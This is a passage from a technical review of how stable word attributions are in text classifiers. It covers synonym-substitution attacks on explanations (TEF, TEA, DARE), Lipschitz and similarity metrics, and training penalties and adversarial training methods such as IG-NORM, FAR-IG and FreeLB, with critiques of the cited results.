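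Ivankay and colleagues ran TEF on five datasets and six types of classifier, from small convolutional networks to BERT. They tested integrated gradients, plain gradients and attention weights, which some networks use to combine information from different words. TEF lowered the correlation more than random synonym replacement did in every case. No type of classifier was clearly more robust for either gradient method, although the attention weights of the transformer models (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) seemed harder to disturb. The choice of synonym mattered more than the choice of word. Ranking the words at random barely weakened the attack, while picking synonyms at random made it little better than a fully random one.

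They also collected the most common replacement for each word on half of the test texts, then applied this list to the other half without querying the classifier. This still lowered the correlation, but the list replaces "reuters" with "goldman", "movie" with "cinematographic" and "great" with "whopping". TEF does not require a minimum sentence similarity. The similarity scores measured afterwards are mostly above 0.7, but this is a low bar because sentence encoders give high scores even to random swaps. Some of the measured instability is therefore due to changes in the texts' meaning.

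### Dividing by the size of the text change

TEF's score treats a large change in the attributions the same whether the text changed a little or a lot. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, correct this by dividing the attribution distance by the distance $d_s$ between the two texts:

$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde{s}}\; \frac{d\big(A(\tilde{s}), A(s)\big)}{d_s(\tilde{s}, s)}$$

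The altered text must again keep the label, and its distance from the original must stay below a small limit. The idea comes from Lipschitz continuity, where a function has Lipschitz constant $K$ if its outputs never differ by more than $K$ times the distance between its inputs. The score for a classifier and an attribution method is the average of $k(s)$ over a dataset, and a higher score means less robust attributions.

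Suppose one altered text has an attribution distance of 0.4 and a text distance of 0.1, so its ratio is 4. Another has an attribution distance of 0.5 and a text distance of 0.5, so its ratio is 1. The explanation changes more for the second text, but this is a smaller fault because the text changed five times as much.

The attribution distance is the same as in TEF. One option for the text distance is $(1 - \cos)/2$, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of the two sentence vectors, computed with either the Universal Sentence Encoder or the newer MiniLM. Another is the relative increase in perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, here GPT-2. Added grammatical errors are also counted, but not used as a divisor.

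The new attack, TransformerExplanationAttack (TEA), takes its 15 candidates per word from the masked language model DistilBERT instead of from counter-fitted vectors. It masks several words at once to save time. With a limit of 15 replacements in a 100-word text and batches of five, DistilBERT runs three times instead of 15. The table shows three of the paper's examples. Similarities range from 0 to 1, so the text distance is 1 minus the similarity.

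| Original text | Attack | Example of a replacement | Correlation of attributions | Text similarity | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "press the delete key" | TEA | "press" → "hit" | −0.05 | 0.98 | 30 |
| | TEF | "press" → "newspaper" | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.1 |
| News item on Wi-Fi chips | TEA | "chip" → "specification" | 0.27 | 0.98 | 20 |
| | TEF | "new" → "nouveau" | 0.28 | 0.91 | 4 |
| News item on American football | TEA | "streak" → "steelers" | 0.02 | 0.97 | 14.9 |
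| | TEF | "week" → "zou" | 0.22 | 0.90 | 3.4 |

In the Wi-Fi example, both attacks changed the attributions by almost the same amount, but TEA's text stayed closer to the original, so the division gives TEA a ratio five times as high.

The full comparison covers AG News, two sets of film reviews (MR and IMDB), Yelp reviews and a fake-news dataset. The classifiers are a convolutional network, an LSTM, an LSTM with attention, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Each is paired with integrated gradients, plain gradients and, where available, attention weights, which gives 16 combinations per dataset. Ivankay and colleagues let the attacks replace between 1% and 40% of the words and summarised each combination by the area under the curve of $k$. For most combinations, TEA's area was 30% to 50% larger than TEF's with the sentence encoders and 50% to 150% larger with perplexity.

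### How the search and the encoder affect the constant

The better search made the same classifiers and attribution methods look considerably less robust, which shows how much the constant depends on the search. For a given text distance, any search gives only a lower bound on the true maximum of $k(s)$, so scores for two classifiers are comparable only if they come from the same attack with the same limits.

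At each step, TEA's published algorithm keeps the candidate with the largest attribution distance, as TEF does. It uses the text distance only to calculate the final ratio, so it doesn't search for the highest ratio. If it found both of the invented texts above, it would keep the one with attribution distance 0.5 and report a ratio of 1, even though the other has a ratio of 4. Keeping the candidate with the highest ratio would be an easy improvement, but would require one encoder run per candidate.

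The text distance is often very small, so small errors in it change the ratio a lot. In the Wi-Fi example, the attribution distance is 0.365 and the similarity rounds to 0.98. The unrounded similarity could be anywhere from 0.975 to 0.985, so rounding alone allows ratios from about 15 to 24. Averaging over a dataset doesn't reliably fix this. If 99 texts have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 101, the average is 2, twice the typical ratio.

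A more serious problem is that the encoder may score two texts as nearly identical when their meanings differ. In the football item, "ben vs. the streak" became "ben vs. the steelers", which sets Pittsburgh's quarterback against his own team, but the similarity is still 0.97. A changed explanation might be appropriate there, yet under the constant it counts as a severe fault. Candidates from masked language models make this problem more likely, since people in the studies described earlier judged such substitutes the worst at preserving meaning. Replacing "press" with "hit" does preserve the meaning, so the correlation of −0.05 looks like a real fault, though a correlation over a handful of words is unreliable.

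Using perplexity to measure text distance has a different weakness. The distance becomes negative if a substitute makes the text more predictable, and the ratio becomes very large if the perplexity hardly changes, whatever the new word means. Such cases are plausible for TEA because DistilBERT proposes probable words. TEA's larger advantage under this distance also comes partly from the setup, because one language model proposes the words and another scores how natural they are.

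### Comparing two lists of attributions

The attribution distance raises similar questions. Besides the Pearson correlation, studies often use two rank correlations, Spearman's and Kendall's, which ignore the size of the attributions. Spearman's is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, and Kendall's depends on how many pairs of words keep their order. Another common measure is top-$k$ overlap, the share of the $k$ highest-ranked words that appear in both lists. (This $k$ is a number of words, not the constant above.) Two invented examples show how far these measures can disagree:

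| Attributions before | Attributions after | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, 2, 3 | 10, 3, 2, 1 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.49, 0.50, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0% |

In the first example, one word dominates both lists and the minor words change places. Pearson correlation barely drops, while the rank correlations fall close to zero. In the second, two words with almost equal scores swap ranks. This makes no practical difference to a reader, but the top-1 overlap drops to zero.

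Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, found this kind of excessive penalty in images. When the highest attributions move by a pixel or two within the same object, top-$k$ overlap counts them as lost, so random noise can appear as damaging as a purpose-built attack. The paper proposes also counting a top pixel as preserved if it lies next to a top pixel in the other map. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two datasets of small images, the plain overlap after an attack was near 40%, but more than 90% of the new map's top pixels lay on or next to one of the old map's top pixels.

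The closest equivalent in text to neighbouring pixels is a word and its synonym, since neighbouring words can't stand in for each other. Burger (2025), in *Quantifying True Robustness*, gives the example of a patient who writes "I'm worried" in one version and "I'm alarmed" in another. Each word ranks third in its explanation, but standard measures treat "worried" as gone and "alarmed" as new. The two explanations have seven words each and share four, so their Jaccard index, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words, is 4/10 = 0.40. Burger counts each replaced word as a partial match according to its similarity to the original, which raises the index to 0.64. For example, three replaced words with a similarity of 0.8 each would give (4 + 2.4)/10 = 0.64.

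The similarities in Burger's main experiments come from GloVe vectors, which also place antonyms close together, so this correction could fail to penalize swaps that reverse the meaning. Burger reports that the main conclusions also hold with WordNet synonyms, which avoid this problem.

The choice of measure can decide the outcome of a whole study. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, attacked LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs on randomly altered copies of the text. They counted an attack as successful when the similarity between the explanations fell to a set threshold. On short descriptions of medical symptoms, with a threshold of 50%, the success rates were:

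| Similarity measure | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Kendall | 100% |
| Jaccard | 98% |
| Spearman | 92% |
| Rank-biased overlap, strong emphasis on top words | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, weaker emphasis on top words | 8% |

This study's version of Kendall's measure is unusually strict. It counts the positions at which the two lists contain different words, so a single new word at the top can shift all the others and reduce the similarity to zero. LIME's random sampling also makes two runs on the same text differ, which Burger and colleagues consider the main reason for Kendall's high rate. Smoothed gradients involve random noise too, so a stability test for either method should first measure how much the attributions vary when the text doesn't change.

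*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021), an early study of integrated gradients and LIME on text, illustrates two further pitfalls. It sets negative Spearman correlations to zero, so a completely reversed ranking scores the same as an unrelated one. It also reports the overlap among the top 50% of words, but two unrelated rankings would share half of those words on average.

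Pearson and rank correlations also ignore a uniform change in scale. If the attributions fall from (3, 1, 0) to (0.3, 0.1, 0), every correlation is 1 and the attribution distance is 0. But for integrated gradients with a neutral baseline, this change means the logit has fallen from 4 to 0.4. The constant therefore doesn't reflect that the prediction has come close to flipping.

### When a changed explanation is correct

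Even with ideal distances, a high constant doesn't show that the attribution method is at fault. Suppose a classifier adds up fixed word weights, with −3 for "terrible", −1 for "awful", −1 for "boring" and 0 for "film". The attributions are (−3, −1, 0) for "terrible boring film" and (−1, −1, 0) for "awful boring film", which exactly match what the model does. Their correlation is 0.76, so the attribution distance is 0.12, and a text distance of 0.02 gives a ratio of about 6. The fault is in the classifier, which gives two near-synonyms very different weights.

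*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) makes this objection to attack-based tests in general, because their results depend on the model's robustness as well as on the attribution method. It proposes comparing inputs that the model represents as similar. This separates the two causes better, but it no longer tests whether explanations stay the same for texts a person would consider equivalent. The combined result may be more relevant to someone who relies on the whole system. Training methods such as DARE are meant to improve that result by changing the classifier rather than the attribution method.

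### Why the constant doesn't measure prediction robustness

IGSG uses the attributions at one input to estimate how easily that input's label could change. The Lipschitz constant compares the attributions of two texts. It excludes every altered text whose label has changed, although these label changes are the failures that prediction robustness measures.

This can even make a fragile classifier look good. Suppose a classifier changes its label on 90 of 100 altered texts. The maximum then covers only the other ten, and if their attributions barely change, the constant is low. Another classifier might keep its label on all 100 texts but have a high constant because its attributions change greatly on one of them. Someone who wants to prevent label changes should prefer the second classifier.

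Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured both properties on the same models. Their data are tables of web-address and network-traffic features, not text. They compared random forests, which average many decision trees, with XGBoost, which adds up many small trees. Their Robustness Index is the accuracy under attack, averaged over shifts from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. Their Explainability Stability Index (ESI) is

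$$\text{ESI} = 1 - \frac{\text{average drift over all shift sizes}}{\text{drift at the largest shift}}$$

where drift is the mean absolute change in the attributions. The attributions are SHAP values, which divide the output among the features by averaging over the ways of adding them. ZOO, one of the attacks, estimates gradients from small changes to the input. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. Higher values mean more robust or more stable.

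| Dataset | Model | Robustness, ZOO | Robustness, Square | ESI, ZOO | ESI, Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | Random forest | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.287 | 0.230 |
| | XGBoost | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.111 | 0.117 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network traffic) | Random forest | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.142 | 0.184 |
| | XGBoost | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.068 | 0.155 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | Random forest | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.140 | 0.093 |
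| | XGBoost | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.056 | 0.176 |

The most striking contrast is on phishing addresses, where XGBoost has a robustness of 0.980 and an ESI of 0.111. Rajhans and Khawarev point out that the high robustness is an artefact. Tree models have no useful gradients for ZOO to estimate, so its changes are practically random. Under Square Attack, robustness falls to 0.362. Still, ZOO's changes shifted the attributions while barely affecting accuracy, so the explanations were less stable than the predictions under those particular changes.

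The results on UNSW-NB15 are better evidence about whole models. XGBoost's predictions were more robust under both attacks, but its ESI was lower under both. Under ZOO, its ESI was lower in all five repetitions with different random seeds. Ranking these two models by explanation stability would therefore put the one with less robust predictions first.

One weakness of the ESI is that it describes only the shape of the drift curve, not the amount of drift. If drift rises steadily from 0 to 100, the ESI is 0.5. If drift jumps to 1 at the smallest shift and stays there, the ESI is close to 0, even though the attributions changed far less than in the first case. Rajhans and Khawarev say this explains the reversed order on HIKARI-2021 under Square Attack, where XGBoost has the higher ESI despite about ten times the absolute drift. The absolute figures aren't directly comparable either, since one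 model's attributions are in log-odds and the other's are in probabilities. The ESI also includes inputs whose label changed, even though their attributions would be expected to change too.

Other results suggest that stable attributions and robust predictions are related. In a small neural network that Rajhans and Khawarev trained on the phishing data, the features with the largest gradients also had the largest attribution drift. Wang and colleagues argue theoretically that making attributions more robust can make predictions more robust, because penalising the size of the gradient helps both. Kamath and colleagues found that adversarially trained image models had more stable attributions on smaller datasets, but not on larger ones. A low Lipschitz constant may therefore be a weak sign of robust predictions, but it can't replace testing the classifier with an attack that tries to change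 the label.

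## Training a text classifier with gradient and attribution penalties

Training can lower any differentiable score by adding it to the classification loss. The general form is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x), y) + \lambda\, P(x, y; \theta)\big]$$

where $P$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training. With a very large $\lambda$, the model does best by giving every text the same output, because a constant output has no gradients or attributions to penalise. Useful values lie somewhere in between.

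IGSG supplies one choice of $P$ for categorical data. A brief literature search found no published version or test of IGSG for text, though it could have missed one. The closest method it found is REGEX (Li, He and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement*). REGEX penalises the size of the loss gradient with respect to the embeddings. It also shifts the embeddings to where the output changes most and penalises that change, and it pulls the model's attention weights towards its integrated-gradients attributions. Together, these additions make training take 2.1 times as long.

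On six review datasets, REGEX made explanations more faithful, meaning that they more closely matched what the model relied on. Faithfulness was measured by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which don't test whether replacing a word with a synonym would change the predicted label. The baseline was trained with the classification loss alone, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gradient penalty caused the improvement.

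### Penalties from image research

*Robust Attribution Regularization* draws the integrated-gradients path from the original input to an altered one, instead of from a neutral baseline. With $N(x)$ for the allowed altered inputs, its objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x), y) + \lambda \max_{x' \in N(x)} s\big(IG(x, x')\big)\Big]$$

Here $IG(x, x')$ lists each feature's contribution to the change in loss between the two inputs, and $s$ reduces the list to one number. By completeness, the contributions add up to the change in loss, so if $s$ is their sum and $\lambda$ is 1, the objective becomes the highest loss among the altered inputs, as in ordinary adversarial training. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) likewise describes attribution robustness as an extension of the robust prediction objective.

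Large contributions of opposite sign can cancel in a plain sum. The paper's IG-NORM method therefore penalises the sum of their absolute values, and IG-SUM-NORM adds the same term to the adversarial training loss. A cruder version replaces the whole path with one gradient at the original input, which gives the input gradient penalty described earlier.

The table compares the two methods with adversarial training on four image datasets. GTSRB contains traffic signs. The overlap is between the top-$k$ pixels by attribution before and after an attack on the attributions.

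| Dataset | Adversarial accuracy: adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM | Overlap: adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.5% | 81.4% | 88.2% | 62.6% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.0% | 66.0% | 70.3% | 46.1% | 59.2% | 72.1% |
| GTSRB | 83.2% | 75.2% | 77.1% | 68.9% | 74.8% | 74.0% |
| Flower | 41.9% | 24.3% | 47.1% | 55.9% | 64.7% | 66.3% |

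Both methods made the attributions more stable on every dataset. The paper calls their prediction robustness comparable to that of adversarial training, but this overstates the results. IG-NORM has lower adversarial accuracy than adversarial training on every dataset, by 7 to 18 points, and IG-SUM-NORM has higher adversarial accuracy only on Flower. The Flower percentages are consistent with a test set of 136 images, in which case the difference would be seven images.

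Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, object to measuring the size of the change in attributions. Suppose the original attributions are (2, 1). The altered attributions (4, 2) and (0, 2) are equally far from them, at a distance of about 2.24. But (4, 2) keeps the order of the features and has a cosine similarity of 1 with the original, while (0, 2) reverses the order and has a similarity of only 0.45. Wang and Kong prove that, under certain assumptions, higher cosine similarity goes with higher expected Kendall correlation. Their integrated gradients regularizer (IGR) therefore penalises the angle between the two lists:

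$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x'), y) + \lambda\big(1 - \cos(IG(x), IG(x'))\big)\Big]$$

Here the attributions explain the correct label's logit, with a black image as the baseline. The altered input $x'$ comes from an ordinary attack on the label, so training doesn't need a second search for inputs that disturb the attributions. Like the correlations discussed earlier, the cosine doesn't change when all the attributions shrink by the same factor, so the first term has to keep the predicted label correct.

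IGR can make explanations much more stable without making predictions much more robust. Wang and Kong added it to three kinds of adversarial training on three image datasets. Explanation stability improved most for TRADES, which penalises differences between the outputs for original and altered inputs. On MNIST, the overlap of important pixels after an attack rose from 36.4% to 56.1%, but accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack only rose from 99.21% to 99.26%. Across all nine combinations of method and dataset, adversarial accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +2.1 points. The largest gain, for standard adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST, came with a fall in accuracy on unaltered images from 89.8% to 81.0%.

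### Why these penalties need second derivatives

Training a model requires the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. A gradient penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the input, so training with one requires differentiating twice. For example, let $F = w^2 x$, where $w$ is a weight and $x$ is an input. The derivative with respect to $x$ is $w^2$, so the squared-gradient penalty is $w^4$. Reducing this penalty requires its derivative with respect to $w$, which is $4w^3$.

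A classifier the size of BERT has about 108 million weights, and a 45-token input has 34,560 embedding coordinates, so a full table of these mixed second derivatives would have about 3.7 trillion entries. Software avoids building this table by recording the first backward pass and running a second one through the record, which directly gives the one combination of entries that training needs.

Training with gradient or attribution penalties is feasible but slow. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as the calculation it differentiates, so if a forward pass takes 1 unit, an ordinary training step takes about 3. With a gradient penalty, the forward pass and first backward pass take 3 units, and the pass back through both takes another 6, for a total of 9. An integrated-gradients penalty with 20 points on the path repeats this work at every point, which takes about 180 units,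 or 60 times as much compute as an ordinary step.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* found that a plain gradient penalty slowed training by a factor of about four. Its image models included ViT-B/16, a transformer that treats patches of an image much as BERT treats tokens. Memory is also a constraint, because the software normally has to keep the intermediate results for every point on the path until the last backward pass.

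Optimisation can also fail. At the end of IG-NORM training on MNIST, the classification loss was about 1, but the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. *Robust Attribution Regularization* also reports that training became very unstable as networks got deeper, and suggests that second derivatives may be the cause. This instability is a concern for BERT, whose standard version has 12 transformer layers.

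### Image results without an explicit penalty

One way to avoid this overhead is to change the training procedure and leave the loss unchanged. The implicit-regularization paper uses a learning rate, which scales each weight update, close to the highest that keeps training stable. If the loss around a minimum is a parabola with curvature $c$, gradient descent settles there only when the learning rate is below $2/c$. Raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore lowers the curvature limit from 20 to 10, so larger steps push training towards flatter minima.

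This is curvature with respect to the weights, but the stability of gradient attributions depends on curvature with respect to the input. The paper proves that the two are linked under assumptions that include training close to convergence and a condition on how the network's layers respond to the learning rate. It tests the idea on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. Sensitivity here measures how far an attack can rotate the attributions, so lower is better.

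| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Explicit gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

The high learning rate did about as well as the explicit penalty and took no more computation than ordinary training. But the transformer had little sensitivity to begin with, and explanations based on its attention weights often didn't improve. The models were also trained from scratch, whereas most text classifiers start from a pretrained model, and a high learning rate may overwrite what that model learned in pretraining. The sensitivity measure doesn't capture how easily labels flip.

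Adversarial training also affects image explanations by concentrating the gradient on a few pixels. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) gives a theoretical account of this effect. For two-layer networks, adversarial training acts like an added penalty on absolute size, which is known to push small values to zero. Chalasani and colleagues found the same pattern in their advertising models. In a text classifier, this concentration could be harmful when an attacker replaces a few words completely.

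Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) report another trade-off in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*. In their experiments, adversarial training made explanations sparser and less sensitive to random noise in the image. But it worsened relative output stability, which compares the change in the explanation with the change in the logits (lower is better). On Fashion-MNIST, this measure rose from 11.0 to 13.1 for plain gradients. Adding a block that blurs the network's internal feature maps lowered it to 11.8, with almost no loss of sparsity or adversarial accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the measure rose from 2.33 to 2.55, and the block lowered it only to 2.54.

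The trade-off may partly come from the measure. Suppose altering a text changes the explanation by 0.4 and the logits by 0.2, a ratio of 2. If adversarial training cuts these changes to 0.2 and 0.05, the ratio rises to 4, even though both the explanation and the logits are more stable.

The blurring doesn't transfer directly to text either. Neighbouring pixels usually show the same object, but the words in "not good" have different functions, and averaging their internal representations could obscure the negation.

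### DARE: training biomedical classifiers for stable explanations

*DARE* (Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard, 2023) adapts FAR, an image method of this kind, to text. FAR trains a model on inputs that an attack has altered to disturb the model's attributions. It assumes that every point in the input space is a valid input, which is true of pixels but not of embeddings, so *DARE* replaces FAR's gradient-based attack with a search over real words.

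The search, also called DARE, ranks words by how much small shifts in their embeddings change the attribution distance. It then tries substitutes from a masked language model suited to the field. On cancer abstracts, for example, PubMedBERT, which was trained on biomedical papers, included the hidden word in its top five predictions 91% of the time, compared with 73% for DistilBERT.

Training repeats two steps. For a text $s$, the search first looks for the altered text $\tilde{s}$ that maximises

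$$(1 - \gamma)\, L(\tilde{s}) + \gamma\, d\big(A(\tilde{s}), A(s)\big)$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance between the two lists of attributions. The second step updates the weights to lower

$$(1 - \delta)\, L(\tilde{s}) + \delta\, d\big(A(\tilde{s}), A(s)\big)$$

Ivankay and colleagues call this method FAR-IG when the attributions are computed with integrated gradients. For the cancer abstracts, they set both $\gamma$ and $\delta$ to 0.85. For the drug reviews, they list $\gamma = 0$ and $\delta = 0.7$, which would mean that the search was meant only to raise the classification loss, while the update also stabilised the attributions.

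They used three datasets:

- Hallmarks of Cancer has 1,852 abstracts of biomedical papers with ten possible labels, and an abstract can have several. The classifier is BioLinkBERT, reading up to 256 tokens.
- Drug Reviews has 215,063 patient reviews in five rating classes. The classifier is RoBERTa, reading up to 128 tokens.
- MIMIC-III provides 59,647 hospital discharge summaries with the 50 most frequent diagnosis codes as labels. The classifier is Clinical-Longformer, reading up to 4,096 tokens.

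The attacks could change 5% of the words, or 0.5% for MIMIC-III. The table gives the cosine similarity between the integrated-gradients attributions before and after an attack. It also gives the Lipschitz constant, for which lower is better. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds.

| Dataset | Training | Similarity of attributions | Lipschitz constant | F1, unaltered text | F1, attacked text |
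|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer abstracts | Ordinary | 0.06 | 2.2 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| | Adversarial | 0.46 | 1.3 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| | FAR-IG | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Drug reviews | Ordinary | 0.48 | 3.3 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| | Adversarial | 0.49 | 2.8 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| | FAR-IG | 0.86 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Discharge summaries | Ordinary | 0.00 | 2.8 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| | Adversarial | 0.00 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

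FAR-IG clearly made the explanations more stable, and the improvement carried over to plain gradients, attention weights and another attribution method, DeepLIFT. Its predictions were no more robust than those from adversarial training. On the cancer abstracts, F1 fell by 9 points on unaltered text and rose by only 1 point on attacked text. Small differences in F1 are doubtful because the adversarially trained model for discharge summaries has a higher F1 on attacked text than on unaltered text, which an effective attack shouldn't produce.

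DARE was also used both for the search during FAR-IG training and for the test afterwards, and the same language models proposed substitutes in both. Ivankay and colleagues acknowledge that it guarantees no minimum robustness, so a stronger attack could still change the explanations.

Some of the attack's substitutes aren't synonyms. In a review of a diabetes drug, it replaced "blood sugar control" with "blood pressure control". In a review of an antidepressant, it replaced "sexual dysfunction" with "nerve dysfunction", and the medical sentence encoder still gave the original and altered texts a similarity of 0.93. Training on such pairs teaches a model to give the same explanation for different medical statements.

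FAR-IG needs so much memory that it processed only 4 cancer abstracts at a time, compared with 128 in ordinary training. On drug reviews, the batch size fell from 64 to 8. Ivankay and colleagues trained on four Nvidia A100 graphics processors and warn that FAR training becomes a bottleneck without such hardware. They report no FAR-IG results for the discharge summaries, plausibly because inputs of up to 4,096 tokens would need too much memory.

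### How a plain gradient penalty can harm a text classifier

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) states that gradient penalties from image research are less effective on text because text is discrete. Such penalties also treat every direction in the embedding space alike, which is a problem because a text classifier should ignore some word changes and respond strongly to others.

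Suppose the gradient of a sentiment score with respect to a word's embedding is (3, 1). A synonym's embedding differs from the word's by (0, 0.5), so swapping it in changes the score by 3 × 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. An antonym's embedding differs by (1, 0), so that swap changes the score by 3. Training should remove the model's sensitivity to the synonym swap while keeping its sensitivity to the antonym swap.

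The squared size of the gradient is 3² + 1² = 10, and 9 of that comes from the coordinate that separates the word from its antonym. Removing the unwanted sensitivity to the synonym would lower the penalty only from 10 to 9, while removing the useful sensitivity to the antonym would lower it to 1 without changing the synonym's effect.

The classification loss counteracts this, so the outcome depends on both terms. As a simplified classification loss, take $(g_1 - 3)^2 + (g_2 - 1)^2$, which is lowest when the gradient $(g_1, g_2)$ is (3, 1). The table compares a penalty on the whole gradient with a penalty on the synonym's effect alone, each weighted to halve that effect.

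| Penalty | Weight $\lambda$ | Resulting gradient | Effect of synonym | Effect of antonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (3, 1) | 0.5 | 3 |
| $\lambda(g_1^2 + g_2^2)$ | 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| $\lambda(0.5\,g_2)^2$ | 4 | (3, 0.5) | 0.25 | 3 |

The whole-gradient penalty halves both effects. If it does this by halving all the outputs, it also halves the distance to the decision boundary, so the synonym is as likely to flip the label as before.

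### A penalty restricted to admissible substitutions

The last row of the table suggests penalising the gradient only in the directions of allowed substitutes. The following formula is an illustration and not a tested method:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L(f(x), y) + \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{|S_i|} \sum_{b \in S_i} \big(g_i \cdot (e_b - e_i)\big)^2$$

The text has $n$ words. $S_i$ is the substitution set of the word at position $i$, and $e_i$ and $e_b$ are the embeddings of that word and a substitute. The vector $g_i$ is the gradient, at position $i$, of the gap between the correct label's logit and the highest other logit. Each bracketed term is HotFlip's estimate of how much one swap would change this gap. Squaring penalises one swap with a large effect more than several swaps with small effects, much as the sum of squared attributions penalises concentration.

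With ten substitutes, the penalty restricts the gradient in at most ten directions, out of 768 in a BERT-sized embedding, which leaves the model a lot of freedom. Like other scores based on differences between embeddings, the penalty doesn't fall when the embeddings are only rescaled.

The formula uses logits because the loss gradient shrinks as a prediction becomes more confident. For example, multiplying every logit in a two-label classifier by 5/3 changes no predicted label on any original or altered text. But where a text's logit rises from 3 to 5, the loss gradient falls to less than a quarter of its previous size. A penalty on the loss gradient, such as the one in REGEX, therefore rewards confidence as well as robustness. Shrinking all the logits lowers a logit-based penalty without making any prediction more robust, but the classification loss counteracts this.

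The weakest part is the linear estimate, which can be zero for a damaging swap, as with the earlier function $F(e) = e^2$. Training could therefore lower the penalty by making the model flat at the exact embeddings of the training words and steep just beyond them, while real substitutions stayed just as damaging. Integrated gradients from the word to each substitute would detect the steep part but require much more computation.

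The penalty also considers one swap at a time, so it misses combined effects like the one in the either-or model.

If the substitution sets wrongly include antonyms, the penalty removes sensitivity that the task needs. Even a correct set can remove some of it, because the step from "good" to "fine" in embedding space may point partly in the same direction as the step from "good" to "bad". Weighting each substitute by its semantic similarity to the original word would reduce the problem, but only if synonyms score higher than antonyms.

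A simpler alternative is to put the substitute into the text and penalise the actual change in the output. This needs no second derivatives or linear estimate. By the rough count above, a training step with the restricted penalty takes about 9 units of computation, the same as ordinary training on the original text and two altered copies. The penalty estimates the effects of all 450 swaps in a 45-word text with ten substitutes per word. The two copies test far fewer swaps, but they give exact effects and can each combine several changes, so their usefulness depends on how well the training method chooses them.

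## Training against the worst combination of synonyms

Altered copies chosen at random rarely include the damaging ones. In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) estimated that an IMDB film review has about $6^{108}$ synonym combinations on average. Under the same attack, their models trained on deliberately chosen alterations were 46 percentage points more accurate than models trained on random combinations. The gap was only 7.8 points on SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs in which the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

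Methods that choose their changes deliberately differ mainly in where they search for them. Some search a continuous region of the embedding space, which lets them follow gradients, and others try only real words.

### A ball around the embeddings

The simplest region ignores synonyms altogether. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, shift a text's embeddings $X$ by a vector $\delta$ and look for the shift within a radius $\epsilon$ that raises the loss most:

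$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f(X + \delta), y)\Big]$$

FreeLB starts from a small random shift and takes several steps up the gradient, returning to the ball whenever a step leaves it. Each backward pass also provides the gradients for the model's weights. FreeLB averages these gradients over all the steps and then updates the weights once.

FreeLB was designed to improve accuracy on unaltered text rather than resistance to attacks. On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, it raised BERT's average score from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of a large RoBERTa model from 88.5 to 88.8.

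A ball has two weaknesses as a defence against synonym swaps. The first is that the steepest step within it can point towards a word with a different meaning. In the earlier example, where the gradient was (3, 1) and the antonym lay along the first coordinate, the steepest step of length 0.5 is (0.47, 0.16). This step goes mostly towards the antonym, so training on it teaches the model to ignore the difference between the word and its antonym.

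The second is distance. Zhu and colleagues argue that their adversary is strictly stronger than one limited to real text, because it can also reach points where no word exists. This is true only if the ball is large enough to contain the substitutes. According to *SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024), real word swaps often move an embedding further than the usual radius allows. A larger radius covers more synonyms but also more unrelated words.

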